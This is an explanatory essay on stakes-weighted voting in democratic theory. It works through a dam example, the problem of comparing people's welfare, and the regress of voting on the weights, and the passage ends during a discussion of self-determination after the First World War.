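# Who Decides Each Person's Stake? Voting Weights and the Regress of Setting Them

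## What does it mean to weight votes by stakes?

Stakes-weighted voting is a proposal from democratic theory that people should cast more votes on decisions that matter more to them. A person's stake in a decision is how much better or worse one option is for her than another. Her voting weight, which is the number of votes or fraction of a vote she casts, would increase with her stake. A tenant who could lose her home over a rezoning plan would cast more votes on it than a neighbour who could lose some afternoon sun, but the neighbour might cast more votes on the next decision.

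Ordinary elections give every adult citizen one vote, whatever their stake, and give people outside the country none. Defenders of weighting think this is often fine, because citizens' stakes in a general election are roughly alike, but they think it goes wrong when stakes are very unequal. Weighting votes, however, requires an assessor, a person or body that judges whether one person stands to gain or lose more than another, and this judgment can settle the result before anyone has voted.

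### Who should have a say

The proposal responds to what theorists call the boundary problem, the question of which people should take part in which decisions. An old answer is the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Roman law had a maxim to this effect. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, note that many scholars credit the modern version to the political scientist Robert Dahl, who doubted that anyone would find a better general principle of inclusion.

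The usual alternative is to decide by borders, so that whoever belongs to the territory votes. The philosopher Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, tests this with an invented case. The US government wants to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere and expects the fallout to kill and injure several people. It can test over the Nevada desert, where the fallout would reach only US citizens, or next to the Mexican border, where the wind would carry it onto only Mexican citizens. It holds a referendum in the United States, and the vast majority choose the Mexican border. If borders decide who votes, this referendum was democratically faultless, which hardly anyone will believe. Arrhenius also gives a real case. Sweden built the Barsebäck nuclear plant on its south coast, across the water from Copenhagen. All of Copenhagen lies within 40 kilometres of the plant, yet the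 Danes had almost no democratic influence over where it went.

Boundaries cause the same trouble inside a country. In *Democracy and the Common Good*, Berndt Rasmussen (2013) describes the 2006 referendum on a congestion tax for central Stockholm. About 53% of voters in the city said yes. Commuters from the suburbs would also pay the tax, so 14 surrounding municipalities held their own referendums. When Berndt Rasmussen pools all the votes, about 52.5% are against. The result changed with the electorate, although the pooled figure doesn't fully represent the county because only some municipalities chose to vote.

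The all-affected principle looks better than borders for deciding who votes, but taken literally it gives nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything. The philosopher Robert Goodin accepts something close to this. He thinks everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them. Dahl was less comfortable with the idea. Fung and Gray retell his story of a friend in Latin America who said, half seriously, that his people should vote in US elections because US politics had such consequences for his country. Giving a vote to everyone abroad whom US policy affects would add billions of people to the US electorate and leave each American's vote with very little weight.

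Arrhenius replies that a person has a stake, and so a claim to a vote, only if the available options differ in value for her. When the effects are uncertain, her influence should shrink with the probability that her interests are at stake. Most of the world's people would then have little or no influence on most decisions. This seems right, but it works only if influence comes in degrees. A rule that gives each person either one vote or none must treat the Mexican family under the fallout and a foreign investor with a few shares in a uranium mine as equals.

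### Votes in proportion to stakes

In *Democracy and Proportionality*, the philosopher Brighouse and the economist Fleurbaey (2010) propose the proportionality principle, which states that "Power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes." The principle covers both who gets a say and how large a say they get. People with nothing at stake get no vote, people with a little at stake get a small one, and when everyone has the same amount at stake, the result is one person, one vote. A stake here is an effect on how well someone's life goes, so strong feelings about an issue don't earn anyone extra votes.

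Suppose a dam would benefit 60 upstream residents by 1 unit each and harm 40 downstream residents by 3 units each. With equal votes, and everyone voting for what is better for them, the dam wins 60 to 40. With votes in proportion to stakes, each upstream resident casts 1 vote and each downstream resident casts 3, so the dam loses 120 to 60. The weighted result matches the sum of gains and losses, since total losses would exceed total gains by 60 units.

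Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out that equal votes can produce the same result as weighted votes when enough of the people with little at stake don't vote. If more than 20 of the 60 upstream residents stayed at home, the dam would lose under equal votes too, but nothing guarantees that so many would.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey give three grounds for weighting votes by stakes. The first is equal respect, which is also the usual argument for equal votes. They think people who make the usual argument tacitly assume equal stakes. When stakes are blatantly unequal, equal votes put the people with the most to lose under the will of people who barely care, which looks disrespectful. They distinguish their view from John Stuart Mill's scheme of extra votes for the educated, which they reject because knowing more gives nobody a right to speak for other people's interests.

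Another argument for weighting votes by stakes appeals to autonomy. A person has more control over her life when she alone decides what concerns only her. By extension, people with more at stake in a shared decision should have more control over it. If everyone had an equal say in everything, including where each person lives and what each person thinks, everyone would have the same autonomy, but very little of it.

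The remaining ground is better outcomes. It matters more than its place in the order suggests, because exact proportion, three times the votes for three times the stake, comes from a theorem about outcomes. Respect and autonomy support giving more votes to people with more at stake, but it's hard to see how either yields exact proportion. Brighouse and Fleurbaey partly concede this when they say that the essential thing is the positive relation between power and stakes.

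### Why the weighted count picks the better option

Write I(x) for how well off a person is under option x. Let f be a concave function, one that rises more and more slowly, so that a unit counts for more when it goes to someone who has little. Score each option by adding up f(I(x)) over everyone. Philosophers call a standard of this kind prioritarian, because it gives some priority to the worse off. Now hold a vote between x and y in which each person's voting weight is

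|f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|,

the size of the difference between the two options for her after f has done its work. Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove that if everyone votes for the option that is better for them, the option with the higher score always wins.

In the proof, each person votes for whichever of x and y is better for her, and her vote's weight is the difference between her scores for the two. So x wins when the total gain of the people better off under x is larger than the total loss of the people better off under y. Total gains minus total losses equal the total score of x minus the total score of y, so x wins when its total score is higher.

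If f is the square root, a rise from 100 to 101 weighs about 0.05, because the square root of 101 is about 10.05. A fall from 4 to 1 weighs 1, because the square root goes from 2 to 1. The loss is three times the gain in raw units, but about twenty times the gain after taking square roots. If everyone upstream starts at 100 and everyone downstream at 4, the dam loses by about 40 to 3. If instead the upstream residents rise from 1 to 2 and the downstream residents fall from 100 to 97, the dam wins by about 25 to 6, even though the raw gains and losses are the same.

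The theorem also removes a well-known problem with majority rule. Under equal votes, one majority can prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A, so that no option beats all the others. A weighted vote can't produce such a cycle, because it ranks every option by a single number. However, the assessor must work out new weights for every pair of options, because a voter may care enormously about A against B and not at all about B against C.

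The theorem depends on people voting for their own interests. Brighouse and Fleurbaey admit that voters make mistakes, and they hope that good public deliberation will correct the factual ones. But weighting increases the effect of mistakes by people with more votes. In the dam case, if 11 of the 40 downstream residents wrongly believed that the dam would help them, they would cast their 33 votes for it, and it would pass by 93 to 87.

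Errors in assessing stakes do limited damage when votes are weighted by stakes and counted by plurality, where the option with the most first places wins. Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2023), in *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates*, study how far the winner of an election with any number of options can fall short of the best option in total welfare. In their motivating example, a housing referendum, 10% of residents are renters with 100 units at stake and 90% are homeowners with 1 unit at stake. With equal votes, the homeowners win and more than nine-tenths of the available welfare is lost. They show that, without weighting, any voting rule that uses only people's rankings and no lottery can fall short by an unlimited factor. With votes weighted by stakes, plurality ensures that the best option's welfare is at most the winner's multiplied by the number of options. Most other common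 voting rules have no such limit. If the estimates of stakes are wrong by up to some factor, the possible shortfall under plurality grows by at most that factor.

The dam case fits this result. If an assessor put the downstream loss at 2 units per person instead of 3, the vote would still go against the dam, 80 to 60. The dam would win only if she put the loss below 1.5. Rough measurement is enough here, provided that the errors aren't all in the same direction.

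### If the stakes are known, why vote?

Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out that stakes give "the intensity but not the direction" of people's interests. An assessor can know that a decision will greatly affect a village without knowing whether the villagers will favor it. A new reservoir, for example, might bring them jobs or flood the fields they love. Votes are still needed because someone who knows only the weights can't tell who would gain or lose, and so can't work out which option would win.

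This answer is reasonable, but it limits how the assessor can work. The theorem defines a weight as the gap between two levels of well-being. An assessor who calculated both levels would already know which is higher, so the vote would add nothing. The assessor therefore needs an indirect sign of the gap's size, such as how close people live to the site or how much of their income depends on the river. Such signs are cruder than the theorem assumes, but they may be all that anyone can get, and work by Flanigan and colleagues suggests that crude signs still help.

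### Weights without social justice

Brighouse and Fleurbaey hold that measuring stakes depends on a theory of justice, and their function f gives priority to the worse off. In *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, the political theorists Angell and Huseby (2020) argue that voting weights should not depend on considerations of justice. Under their Independent Proportionality Criterion, a person's voting weight on a decision depends only on how much that decision affects her interests, not on how well off she is by the standard of social justice or on her weight in other decisions. This last condition distinguishes their view from schemes that give everyone the same fixed budget of votes. They base their view on autonomy, which they take to require that people be co-authors of the collective decisions that shape their lives.

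The paper's example of the criterion has three people and three issues. Each person has an immense stake in one issue and a tiny stake in the other two. The paper has no figures for the stakes, only the assumption that the immense one outweighs the two tiny ones together, so the table here uses 5 for an immense stake and 1 for a tiny one.

| | Issue X | Issue Y | Issue Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes (stake 5) | No (stake 1) | No (stake 1) |
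| B | No (stake 1) | Yes (stake 5) | No (stake 1) |
| C | No (stake 1) | No (stake 1) | Yes (stake 5) |
| Equal votes | fails, 1 to 2 | fails, 1 to 2 | fails, 1 to 2 |
| Weighted votes | passes, 5 to 2 | passes, 5 to 2 | passes, 5 to 2 |

With equal votes, each of the three people loses on the one issue they care about and wins on two that barely affect them. Berndt Rasmussen gives an everyday example of a pub that lets its customers vote on the entertainment, an entrance fee and smoking. Each third of the customers can't stand one of the results, so nobody comes.

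Brighouse and Fleurbaey would also accept that table. They and Angell and Huseby disagree about cases where some people are better off than others. Angell and Huseby raise several objections to including justice in the weights. One is that a disadvantaged voter with mistaken views might use his extra votes to elect a president whose policies make him poorer, which would give him still more votes to re-elect her. This could happen, but Angell and Huseby's own criterion avoids the objection mainly because they make no claims about the outcomes it would produce.

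The formula in the theorem gives different stakes to two equally well-off people if a decision hugely affects one and barely affects the other. With the square root, a fall from 100 to 64 weighs 2 and a fall from 100 to 99 weighs about 0.05. Angell and Huseby's objection that Brighouse and Fleurbaey must give the two people equal stakes is therefore mistaken.

Angell and Huseby's best objection is that people disagree about what justice requires, and in a democracy they should settle the question together. Building a theory of justice into the weights settles it beforehand, without a vote. This seems right, but it's not clear that their own view avoids the problem. To find a person's weight, their assessor has to know how many of her interests the decision affects, how important each one is to her and how much the decision affects it. They assume a moral filter that excludes offensive interests,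 such as an interest in harming others. To keep billionaires from gaining votes through their investments, they also suggest that autonomy matters more for people who have little of it, which looks like a way of giving priority to the worse off. Reasonable people could disagree about every one of these judgments, which are also made without a vote.

### Voting weight and voting power

So far, "say" and "influence" have covered both voting weight and voting power. Voting power is a person's chance of changing the outcome, and it need not be proportional to voting weight. Brighouse and Fleurbaey give the example of a voter with one vote who faces three others with two votes each. A majority is four of the seven votes. Any two of the bigger voters have four votes together and win, but one of them and the small voter have only three and lose. The small voter has a seventh of the votes but no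 voting power, because her vote never changes the outcome.

The table above contains a more extreme case. On issue X, A casts 5 of the 7 votes, so A decides alone. B and C have stakes and matching voting weights, but no power. This should make anyone who values weighted voting for the sake of autonomy uncomfortable, since the point was to make everyone concerned a co-author of the decision.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that their theorem supports proportional weights and not proportional power. They add that the difference matters little in large electorates, and that in small ones nobody could divide power in fine proportions anyway. Between two voters, for example, either one has all the power or both have the same amount. This defence seems fair for an electorate of thousands who decide separately, but it is weaker where people vote in blocs. In the dam case, the downstream residents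 hold 120 of the 180 votes, so the upstream residents can't win if the downstream residents all vote the same way. Weighting should work like this if the aim is the better outcome, but weights alone don't give everyone with a stake some real chance to affect the result.

### Who does the measuring

The dam example supplied the figures of 1 and 3, but in a real valley somebody would have to produce them, and there is little in the literature about who. Brighouse and Fleurbaey don't claim to offer a ready-for-use method, and they name no assessor. Angell and Huseby come closest, mentioning "an official body" in a note, but they don't say what body this would be or who would appoint it. They grant that it might find the data very difficult to gather and that gathering the data might intrude on people's privacy. Flanigan and colleagues mostly assume that the stakes are already available to the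 voting rule, at least roughly. In *Proportionality in its place*, Tanasoca (2025) proposes avoiding weighted ballots by having citizens keep equal votes and weigh everyone's stakes themselves before they vote, so every voter, including the 60 who want the dam, would be an assessor.

*The Axiom of Consent* (2026), a formal treatment of how groups authorize decisions, acknowledges the gap more openly. It treats stakes as inputs that someone declares, and it admits that comparing institutions under a declared rule for stakes can't settle every dispute about the rule. In the valley, such a dispute would start at once. The upstream residents need the downstream loss to be set below 1.5 units a head, and the downstream residents need it to be set above that. If the two groups put the figure to a vote, they would first have to agree on how many votes each of them gets.

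## Can one person's stake be compared with another's?

The dam case gives each upstream resident a gain of 1 unit and each downstream resident a loss of 3, and it assumes that a unit is the same size at both ends of the valley. Votes can't confirm this, because they show only that one resident prefers the dam and another prefers the river as it is. Even if everyone ranked a dozen possible dams, the assessor would know only the order of each person's preferences, not whether one person's loss was bigger than another's gain. The economist Amartya Sen explains in his Nobel lecture that votes give no direct way to compare one person's well-being with another's (Sen 1999). Economists call such a judgment an interpersonal comparison.

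If the assessor multiplies every downstream loss by one half before she sets the weights, the vote is a tie. A lower factor makes the dam pass and a higher one makes it fail, so whoever sets the factor decides the outcome, even though no resident's views or circumstances have changed.

*The Inscrutability of the Mind* (Levy and Peart, 2016) quotes the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons on this difficulty. For all we know, Jevons wrote, one mind may be a thousand times more susceptible to feeling than another. If the difference held "in a like ratio in all directions", nobody could discover it. A downstream resident who felt everything a thousand times more strongly would make the same choices she makes now, because her feelings about every option would have grown by the same proportion.

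### What choices reveal

A person's choices between gambles can reveal how strongly they prefer one option to another, as well as the order of their preferences. The economist John Harsanyi, who spent much of his career defending interpersonal comparisons, explains how in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi 2008). Suppose a farmer would rather have an ordinary harvest for certain than toss a coin between a bumper harvest and a failed one. For her, the step from a failed harvest to an ordinary one is bigger than the step from an ordinary harvest to a bumper one. Enough questions like this produce a scale that shows the relative sizes of the gaps between options. Economists call the numbers on this scale cardinal utilities. The philosopher John Rawls and the economist Kenneth Arrow objected that these numbers merely reflect a person's attitude to gambling.

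Even if the numbers do measure strength, they don't solve the problem in the valley, because the farmer's scale, like a temperature scale, has no natural unit. Doubling every number on it would leave all her choices the same. *Two Platitudes about Interpersonal Comparisons* concludes more generally that choice behaviour isn't enough to determine how the strength of one person's preferences compares with another's.

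In voting theory, Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Sen points out that the theorem still holds if the method also uses the strength of each person's preferences but can't compare those strengths between people. Allowing comparisons between people removes the impossibility, and even a ranking of who is better off than whom is enough.

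Comparing how well off two people are is different from comparing how much each would gain or lose. Harsanyi thinks that most everyday comparisons are of gains and losses, and voting weights are comparisons of this kind too. An assessor who only wanted the largest total welfare could ignore how well off each person is. Under Brighouse and Fleurbaey's formula, she has to know this as well as who would lose most, because the formula gives priority to the worse off. If their function is the square root, a fall in welfare from 4 to 1 has a weight of 1. If the zero of that person's scale is set 100 units lower, the same fall runs from 104 to 101 and its weight is about 0.15.

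### Robbins's doubt

Lionel Robbins made the classic case for scepticism in his *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932). He was attacking a popular argument for redistribution, that a person values extra income less the more she has, so moving money from rich to poor raises total satisfaction as long as production doesn't suffer. Robbins objected that this argument applies a law about one person's scale of preferences to a comparison between two people's scales.

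His reason was that nobody could test the result. If two observers disagree about whether A prefers one thing to another, they can ask A or watch what A does. If they disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000, asking won't help, since A and B may each claim to get more. Robbins wrote that testing their blood wouldn't help either, because that would test their blood and not their satisfaction.

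Robbins then imagined someone from another civilisation who insisted that members of his own caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower caste. Robbins thought we could call this claim hateful but couldn't show that it was false. The upstream residents would need to claim much less, because they would be entitled to their dam if they felt things just over twice as strongly as the people downstream.

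Robbins didn't think people should stop making comparisons. He noted that Western democracies assume, for tax purposes, that people in similar circumstances get equal satisfaction from equal incomes, and he was happy to keep this assumption as a convention but refused to call it science. He said that being told as a matter of fact that he was no more capable of satisfaction than his neighbour filled him with "unutterable fury". In a later comment, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, he said that his dispute with the economist Roy Harrod on the subject had very slender practical implications.

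They would be less slender if votes depended on the comparison. If Robbins was right, an assessor could still assign weights of 1 and 3, but they would be a value judgment and she couldn't present them as findings. A resident who lost because of them could reasonably ask why she chose those weights and not others.

### Imagining another person's position

Harsanyi thought that economists and philosophers under the influence of logical positivism, which dismissed claims that nobody could verify, had greatly exaggerated the problem. Someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert wonders which friend would enjoy it most, and usually has some idea. Harsanyi's account of how this is possible starts from the thought that people differ in their satisfactions for reasons: their genes, education and experience. Write A for the resources a person has in some situation and R for a list of her psychological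 characteristics. Her utility is then

U = V(A, R),

where V stands for the psychological laws that determine how well off a person of a given kind is in a given position. V is the same for everyone, so its results are all on one scale.

An assessor who followed Harsanyi would describe a downstream resident's position with and without the dam, add what she knew of the resident's tastes and history, and estimate how much worse off such a person would be. Then she would do the same for someone upstream. Harsanyi admits that we know very little about V and must expect significant errors, particularly about people from a very different culture. He replies to Robbins that a judgment can be mistaken without being meaningless. According to the abstract of his earlier paper, *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (1955), how far the weights have an objective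 basis rather than resting on value judgments depends on how much factual information about people is available.

Harsanyi was confident that we can compare people's ordinary pleasures and calamities, but much less confident about culture. If a group of people say they greatly enjoy an esoteric kind of abstract art that he doesn't, he may have no way of telling whether they really enjoy it or are deceiving themselves. He thought that few public decisions depend on such cases, which seems optimistic for decisions about dams. A flooded house is an ordinary calamity, but the people downstream may care deeply about a flooded shrine that means nothing to the assessor.

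The philosopher Daniel Hausman raises a deeper objection in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1995). He grants that we know roughly how upbringing and circumstances shape what people want. But to compare how well two people's preferences are satisfied, we would need different laws that connect each set of preferences to a common measure of satisfaction, and he sees no evidence that could support them. This objection is strong if welfare consists in getting what one prefers, but much weaker if welfare is a feeling, health, or something else that people have in common.

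### Putting everyone on a scale from 0 to 1

One possible way to compare people's stakes is to give everyone's scale the same length. Under the zero-one rule, the best thing in a person's whole preference ranking scores 1 and the worst scores 0, with everything else in between according to how strongly she prefers it.

Hausman argues that anyone who identifies welfare with the satisfaction of preferences has to accept the rule, which other writers had usually defended as a fair way of treating people. If two people are both at the very bottom of their rankings, neither has any preference satisfied, so neither can be worse off than the other. The same reasoning applies at the top. If the scales have ends and the sizes of the gaps on them are meaningful, fixing both ends leaves only one way to compare everything in between. When people have only an order of preference, Hausman thinks that just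 three positions can be compared: top, bottom and somewhere in the middle. Counting how many options lie above and below a given one doesn't help, because anyone can change the count by dividing the options more finely.

Hausman doesn't recommend the rule. He thinks its results are ethically unacceptable and takes this as a reason to reject the view of welfare that leads to the rule. One odd result is that people lose voting weight when they can imagine more extreme lives. Suppose the dam would move each upstream resident from 0.60 to 0.62 and each downstream resident from 0.60 to 0.54. The stakes are 0.02 and 0.06, and the dam loses as before. Now suppose the downstream residents read about heaven and hell, and can then imagine lives so much better and worse than their own that their scales become three times as long. The same loss now covers only 0.02 of their scale, so everyone has an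 equal vote and the dam wins.

Ruth Weintraub (1996) replied, in a critical note with the same title, that Hausman's arguments for the zero-one rule fail. She adds that his requirement that a view of welfare permit ethically acceptable comparisons is also a problem for other plausible views of what is good for people. If she is right, giving up preference satisfaction wouldn't by itself make the assessor's job easier.

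Nobody could draw up a voter's ranking of everything she has ever imagined, so a practical assessor might apply the rule only to the options on the ballot. Hausman distinguishes this version from his own. With two options, each voter's preferred one scores 1 and the other 0. Every difference is then 1, so everyone who cares at all has the same stake, and weighted voting becomes one person, one vote. The renter who would lose her home and the homeowner who would lose some sunlight get one vote each, even though weighting was supposed to reflect the difference between their stakes.

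With three options, some differences between people's stakes survive, but they depend on the other options on the ballot. Suppose someone adds a larger dam, which would do the upstream residents as much good as the first but leave each downstream resident 30 units worse off than now. For a downstream resident, the river as it is now scores 1, the original dam scores 0.9 and the larger dam scores 0. Her stake in stopping the original dam falls to 0.1, while each upstream resident still has a stake of 1. Anyone who could add a third option could therefore reduce some voters' influence over the original choice by adding one that would be much worse for them.

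| How the assessor scales the stakes | Each upstream vote | Each downstream vote | For and against the original dam |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original units | 1 | 3 | 60 to 120 |
| Downstream losses at half | 1 | 1.5 | 60 to 60 |
| Downstream losses at 0.4 | 1 | 1.2 | 60 to 48 |
| From 0 to 1 over the two options | 1 | 1 | 60 to 40 |
| From 0 to 1 with the larger dam added | 1 | 0.1 | 60 to 4 |

Researchers who study how well voting rules work often assume that each voter's utilities add up to 1, or that each voter gives their favourite option a utility of 1. Flanigan and colleagues observe that this amounts to assuming everyone has the same stake, which they doubt is true in practice.

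### What to count

All these difficulties arise from trying to compare preferences or feelings. An assessor could count something else, and Sen thinks there are good reasons to do so even if feelings were easy to compare, because people adjust to deprivation. A destitute person or an exploited labourer may learn to take pleasure in small things and to want only what seems possible, but Sen insists that they are still deprived. If weights followed reported feelings, a downstream family that had long expected little from life might report a small loss and so get few votes.

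Rawls proposed comparing primary goods instead, which are resources such as income that are useful to people whatever their aims, and are relatively easy to observe. Sen objects that people differ in what they can do with these goods. Someone with an income well above the poverty line may need kidney dialysis, and someone else may live where floods are common. Sen prefers to compare capabilities, the real opportunities people have to live in ways they have reason to value. If two downstream households each lose a tenth of their income, their stakes measured by income are equal, but if one also loses its only clean water, its stake measured by capabilities is much larger.

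The choice of currency can also reverse the result. Suppose the dam would save each upstream household $300 a year on electricity and cost each downstream household $200 a year in lost fishing, with one voter per household. In dollars, the dam wins by $18,000 to $8,000. If the upstream households are comfortable and the downstream households get most of their food from fishing, the dam could easily lose when stakes are measured in basic capabilities.

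Economists have many methods for comparing people without looking into their minds. Sen mentions studies of spending patterns, questionnaires about well-being, surveys of living conditions and the United Nations' Human Development Reports. He says each is easy to criticize, and he doesn't want to rely on any one alone. This is sensible for a researcher studying poverty, who can report several measures side by side, but an assessor has to give each voter a single number.

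Researchers have gone furthest towards a common scale in health. The Global Burden of Disease study, an international effort to estimate the harm from diseases and injuries, gives each condition a disability weight from 0, for no loss of health, to 1, for a loss as bad as death. To set the weights for 2010, Salomon, Vos, Hogan and colleagues (2012), in *Common Values in Assessing Health Outcomes from Disease and Injury*, surveyed nearly 14,000 people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and about 16,000 more on the web. They described two imaginary people with different conditions and asked which was healthier. The more people agreed on the answer, the further apart the two conditions ended up on the scale. The web survey also asked people to compare programmes that saved lives with programmes that prevented illness, and the researchers used the answers to set the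 weights relative to death.

Respondents in different countries seemed to agree, since each survey's results had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the pooled results, except in Bangladesh, where it was 0.75. In *Disability Weights in the Global Burden of Disease 2010*, the health economist Erik Nord (2013) objected that the meaning of the weights was unclear and that the study overstated international agreement.

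Correlation is also the wrong test for voting weights. If one country rated every condition exactly half as severe as another did, their answers would correlate perfectly, yet a factor of one half decides the dam case. Salomon and colleagues also asked respondents who was healthier, not whose life was going worse. Secondary infertility, the inability to have another child, got a weight below 0.01. That may be fair as a measure of health, but many couples would find it absurd as a measure of their loss.

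Disability weights also avoid Robbins's problem instead of solving it. A condition has the same weight whoever has it, so a pianist's injured hand counts as the same loss as a singer's. This is a reasonable convention for planning health services, but Robbins's remark about blood still applies, because a test of health measures only health. Someone has to judge that equal losses of health should count equally, and that health should count at all next to income or home.

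### Stakes and justice

Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that this judgment is a moral one. They say the best way to measure stakes is to rely on a general theory of justice that compares people's situations, and their own theory is liberal and egalitarian. They argue that any measure independent of justice would sometimes make weighted voting work against justice, and their history of the franchise supports them. Old voting systems that excluded people without property were based partly on proportionality, because people at the time thought that only taxpayers had a stake in political decisions. Measuring stakes by taxes paid gives the votes to the rich, while giving priority to the badly off would do roughly the opposite. Supporters of either system could claim to follow the proportionality principle.

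Angell and Huseby object to this concession because people disagree about what justice requires. Brighouse and Fleurbaey soften the point by noting that many theories let a person's interests depend partly on her own view of what matters to her. That view helps identify her aims, but it doesn't determine how much they count relative to her neighbour's.

Arrhenius doubts that any currency from the theory of justice or welfare can measure people's stakes. Suppose someone is so disgusted by what his neighbour reads, or by what she does in her bedroom, that his well-being is seriously at stake. He has what philosophers call nosy preferences, but it seems that he should have no power at all over what she reads or does. Arrhenius concludes that our judgments about which effects entitle people to a say may differ from our judgments about welfare or about what the state should distribute, so democratic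 theorists have to develop their own currency.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey could reply that the proportionality principle protects a person's thoughts and physical integrity because, in their view, only she has a stake in them. But on any ordinary view of welfare, the disgusted neighbour loses something. To say that he has no stake, they must already have decided that this kind of loss doesn't count, and that decision rests on the theory of rights. Arrhenius seems right that the amount of welfare at issue can't settle the matter. His example also shows how much an assessor has to judge before she measures anything. In the valley, she would have to decide whether an upstream resident who simply can't bear the downstream way of life has a stake in flooding it.

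### How exact the weights must be

Without an agreed scale or currency, weighted voting would fail if it needed exact figures, but often it doesn't. *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability* (Sen, 1970) criticizes economists for considering only two possibilities, that welfare is fully comparable between people or not comparable at all. People often make judgments that fit neither, and Sen set out a continuum of assumptions in between. His Nobel lecture gives the example of the emperor Nero and the burning of Rome. Hardly anyone doubts that Nero gained less from the fire than all the other Romans together lost, and people can be sure of this without matching his feelings with theirs unit by unit.

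One way to make this precise is to let the factor that converts each person's units into common ones take any value within a range. One option is then better than another if it comes out ahead for every combination of factors in the range. In the dam case, the combination least favourable to stopping the dam has every upstream factor at the top of the range and every downstream factor at the bottom. Downstream losses add up to twice the upstream gains, so stopping the dam is better as long as the top of the range is less than twice the bottom. With a wider range, some combinations favour the dam and others don't, so this test doesn't rank the two options.

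In Flanigan and colleagues' housing example, the renters' stakes total 1,000 units for every 90 of the homeowners', so the renters win unless the top of the range is more than 11 times the bottom. People can therefore agree that the renters should count more heavily while disagreeing widely about how much more.

It holds partly because there are enough renters. If there were only one, with 100 units at stake, and 99 homeowners with 1 unit each, the totals would be 100 and 99. The renter would still obviously have far more at stake than any one homeowner, but a 2% error in her stake could change the result. The result depends on the ratio between the two sides' totals, which can be close to 1 even when individual stakes differ enormously.

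Flanigan and colleagues' result about errors bounds the damage when the assessor gets a stake wrong. They note that overstating a voter's stake has the same effect on the count as if she really had that much more to gain or lose. Suppose there are two options. Since only relative weights matter, we can assume that the assessor overstates some stakes, by a factor of at most δ, and understates none.

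1. The losing side's true total is no larger than its measured total.
2. Its measured total is no larger than the winning side's measured total.
3. The winning side's measured total is at most δ times its true total.

The losing side therefore had at most δ times as much at stake as the winning side. For example, if the assessor's relative errors never exceed a factor of 1.5, the vote can go wrong only when one side's true total is within 1.5 times the other's, so small errors can reverse only close decisions, which limits how bad the result can be.

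Equal votes are also weights, and in the dam case they overstate the upstream stakes threefold relative to the downstream ones. So an assessor's weights come with a better guarantee than equal votes only if her relative errors are smaller than a factor of 3. In the housing example, she could be wrong by a factor of 50 and still offer a better guarantee than equal votes, though that guarantee would be weak. This favours weighting votes where stakes differ by orders of magnitude and leaving them equal where stakes differ modestly.

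With more than two options, it's unclear what a stake is, even if we can measure people's values perfectly. Flanigan and colleagues ask whether a voter who values three options at 1, 1 and 0 has more at stake than one who values them at 1, 0 and 0. If a stake is the gap between the best and worst options, the two voters have equal stakes, but if it's the sum of the values, the first voter has twice as much at stake.

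Suppose each voter's stake is the gap in value between their best and worst options, with the worst set at zero. In plurality voting with five options, the winner must have at least a fifth of the weighted first-place votes, so its supporters hold at least a fifth of the total stakes. No option can be worth more than that total, so the best option can be at most five times as good as the winner. No rule without a lottery can do much better, because stakes don't measure how much voters value their second choices. For example, four equal groups might each have a different favourite and all rank the same compromise second. The compromise may be nearly as good as each group's favourite or worthless to everyone, and the rankings and stakes would be the same in both cases. A rule that picks one of the favourites may therefore miss an option nearly four times as good, while a rule that picks the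 compromise may choose something worthless. Lotteries can reduce the worst-case ratio to roughly the square root of the number of options.

These limits measure error against a true common scale. Someone who agrees with Robbins that no such scale exists can't say that an assessor is wrong by a factor of 1.5, but can still use the arithmetic to measure how much scales disagree. If the scales people are prepared to defend differ by less than the ratio between the two sides' totals, they all give the same result, so nobody has to decide which is correct.

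Many real comparisons seem to be of this kind. Flanigan and colleagues mention wheelchair ramps, for people who can't enter a building without them, and mask rules, for people with weak immune systems. Comparisons are much more fragile when a small loss to very many people is weighed against a large loss to a few, when the losses are of different kinds, such as jobs and a sacred place, or when the two groups live so differently that Harsanyi's method works least well.

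The dam case is somewhat fragile because its totals differ by a factor of 2, and reasonable people could easily disagree by that much about how fishing grounds compare with cheaper electricity. More research might help if facts about who is more miserable could resolve the disagreement. But Sen observes that if interpersonal comparisons are partly matters of opinion or value, people need a way to combine their different opinions, and finding one itself looks like a problem of social choice.

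## Does choosing the weights require an earlier vote?

Sen's remark suggests voting on the weights first, but that vote would need weights too. Say the valley's 100 residents disagree about how much a downstream loss should count, so they vote on that and use the result to weight the vote on the dam. The upstream residents would win the first vote if everyone had one vote, and the downstream residents would win it if they had three votes each. The residents could hold an earlier vote to choose between these two arrangements, but they would need weights for that one as well, and so on. Political theorists first encountered this regress as a problem about who gets a vote at all.

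### Deciding who the people are

After the First World War the victors redrew the map of Europe, officially on US President Woodrow Wilson's principle of self-determination, which held that each people should govern itself. In 1956 the British lawyer Ivor Jennings wrote that letting the people decide sounded reasonable but was ridiculous, because "the people cannot decide until someone decides who are the people".

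The legal scholar Anthony Whelan (1994), in *Wilsonian Self-Determination and the Versailles Settlement*, defends the principle against this charge but also describes how unevenly the victors answered Jennings's question. In Schleswig, on the border between Denmark and Germany, residents voted in small units. Officials then drew a border to match the pattern of votes, which put Humptrup in Germany and Saed in Denmark, and people generally accepted it. The Czechs, by contrast, got a state as a single people, and it included many border areas where most residents were German. Germans in Czechoslovakia counted as a minority from the start, although they had counted as a people in Schleswig. Wilson's secretary of state, Robert Lansing, wondered whether the president had in mind "a race, a territorial area, or a community".

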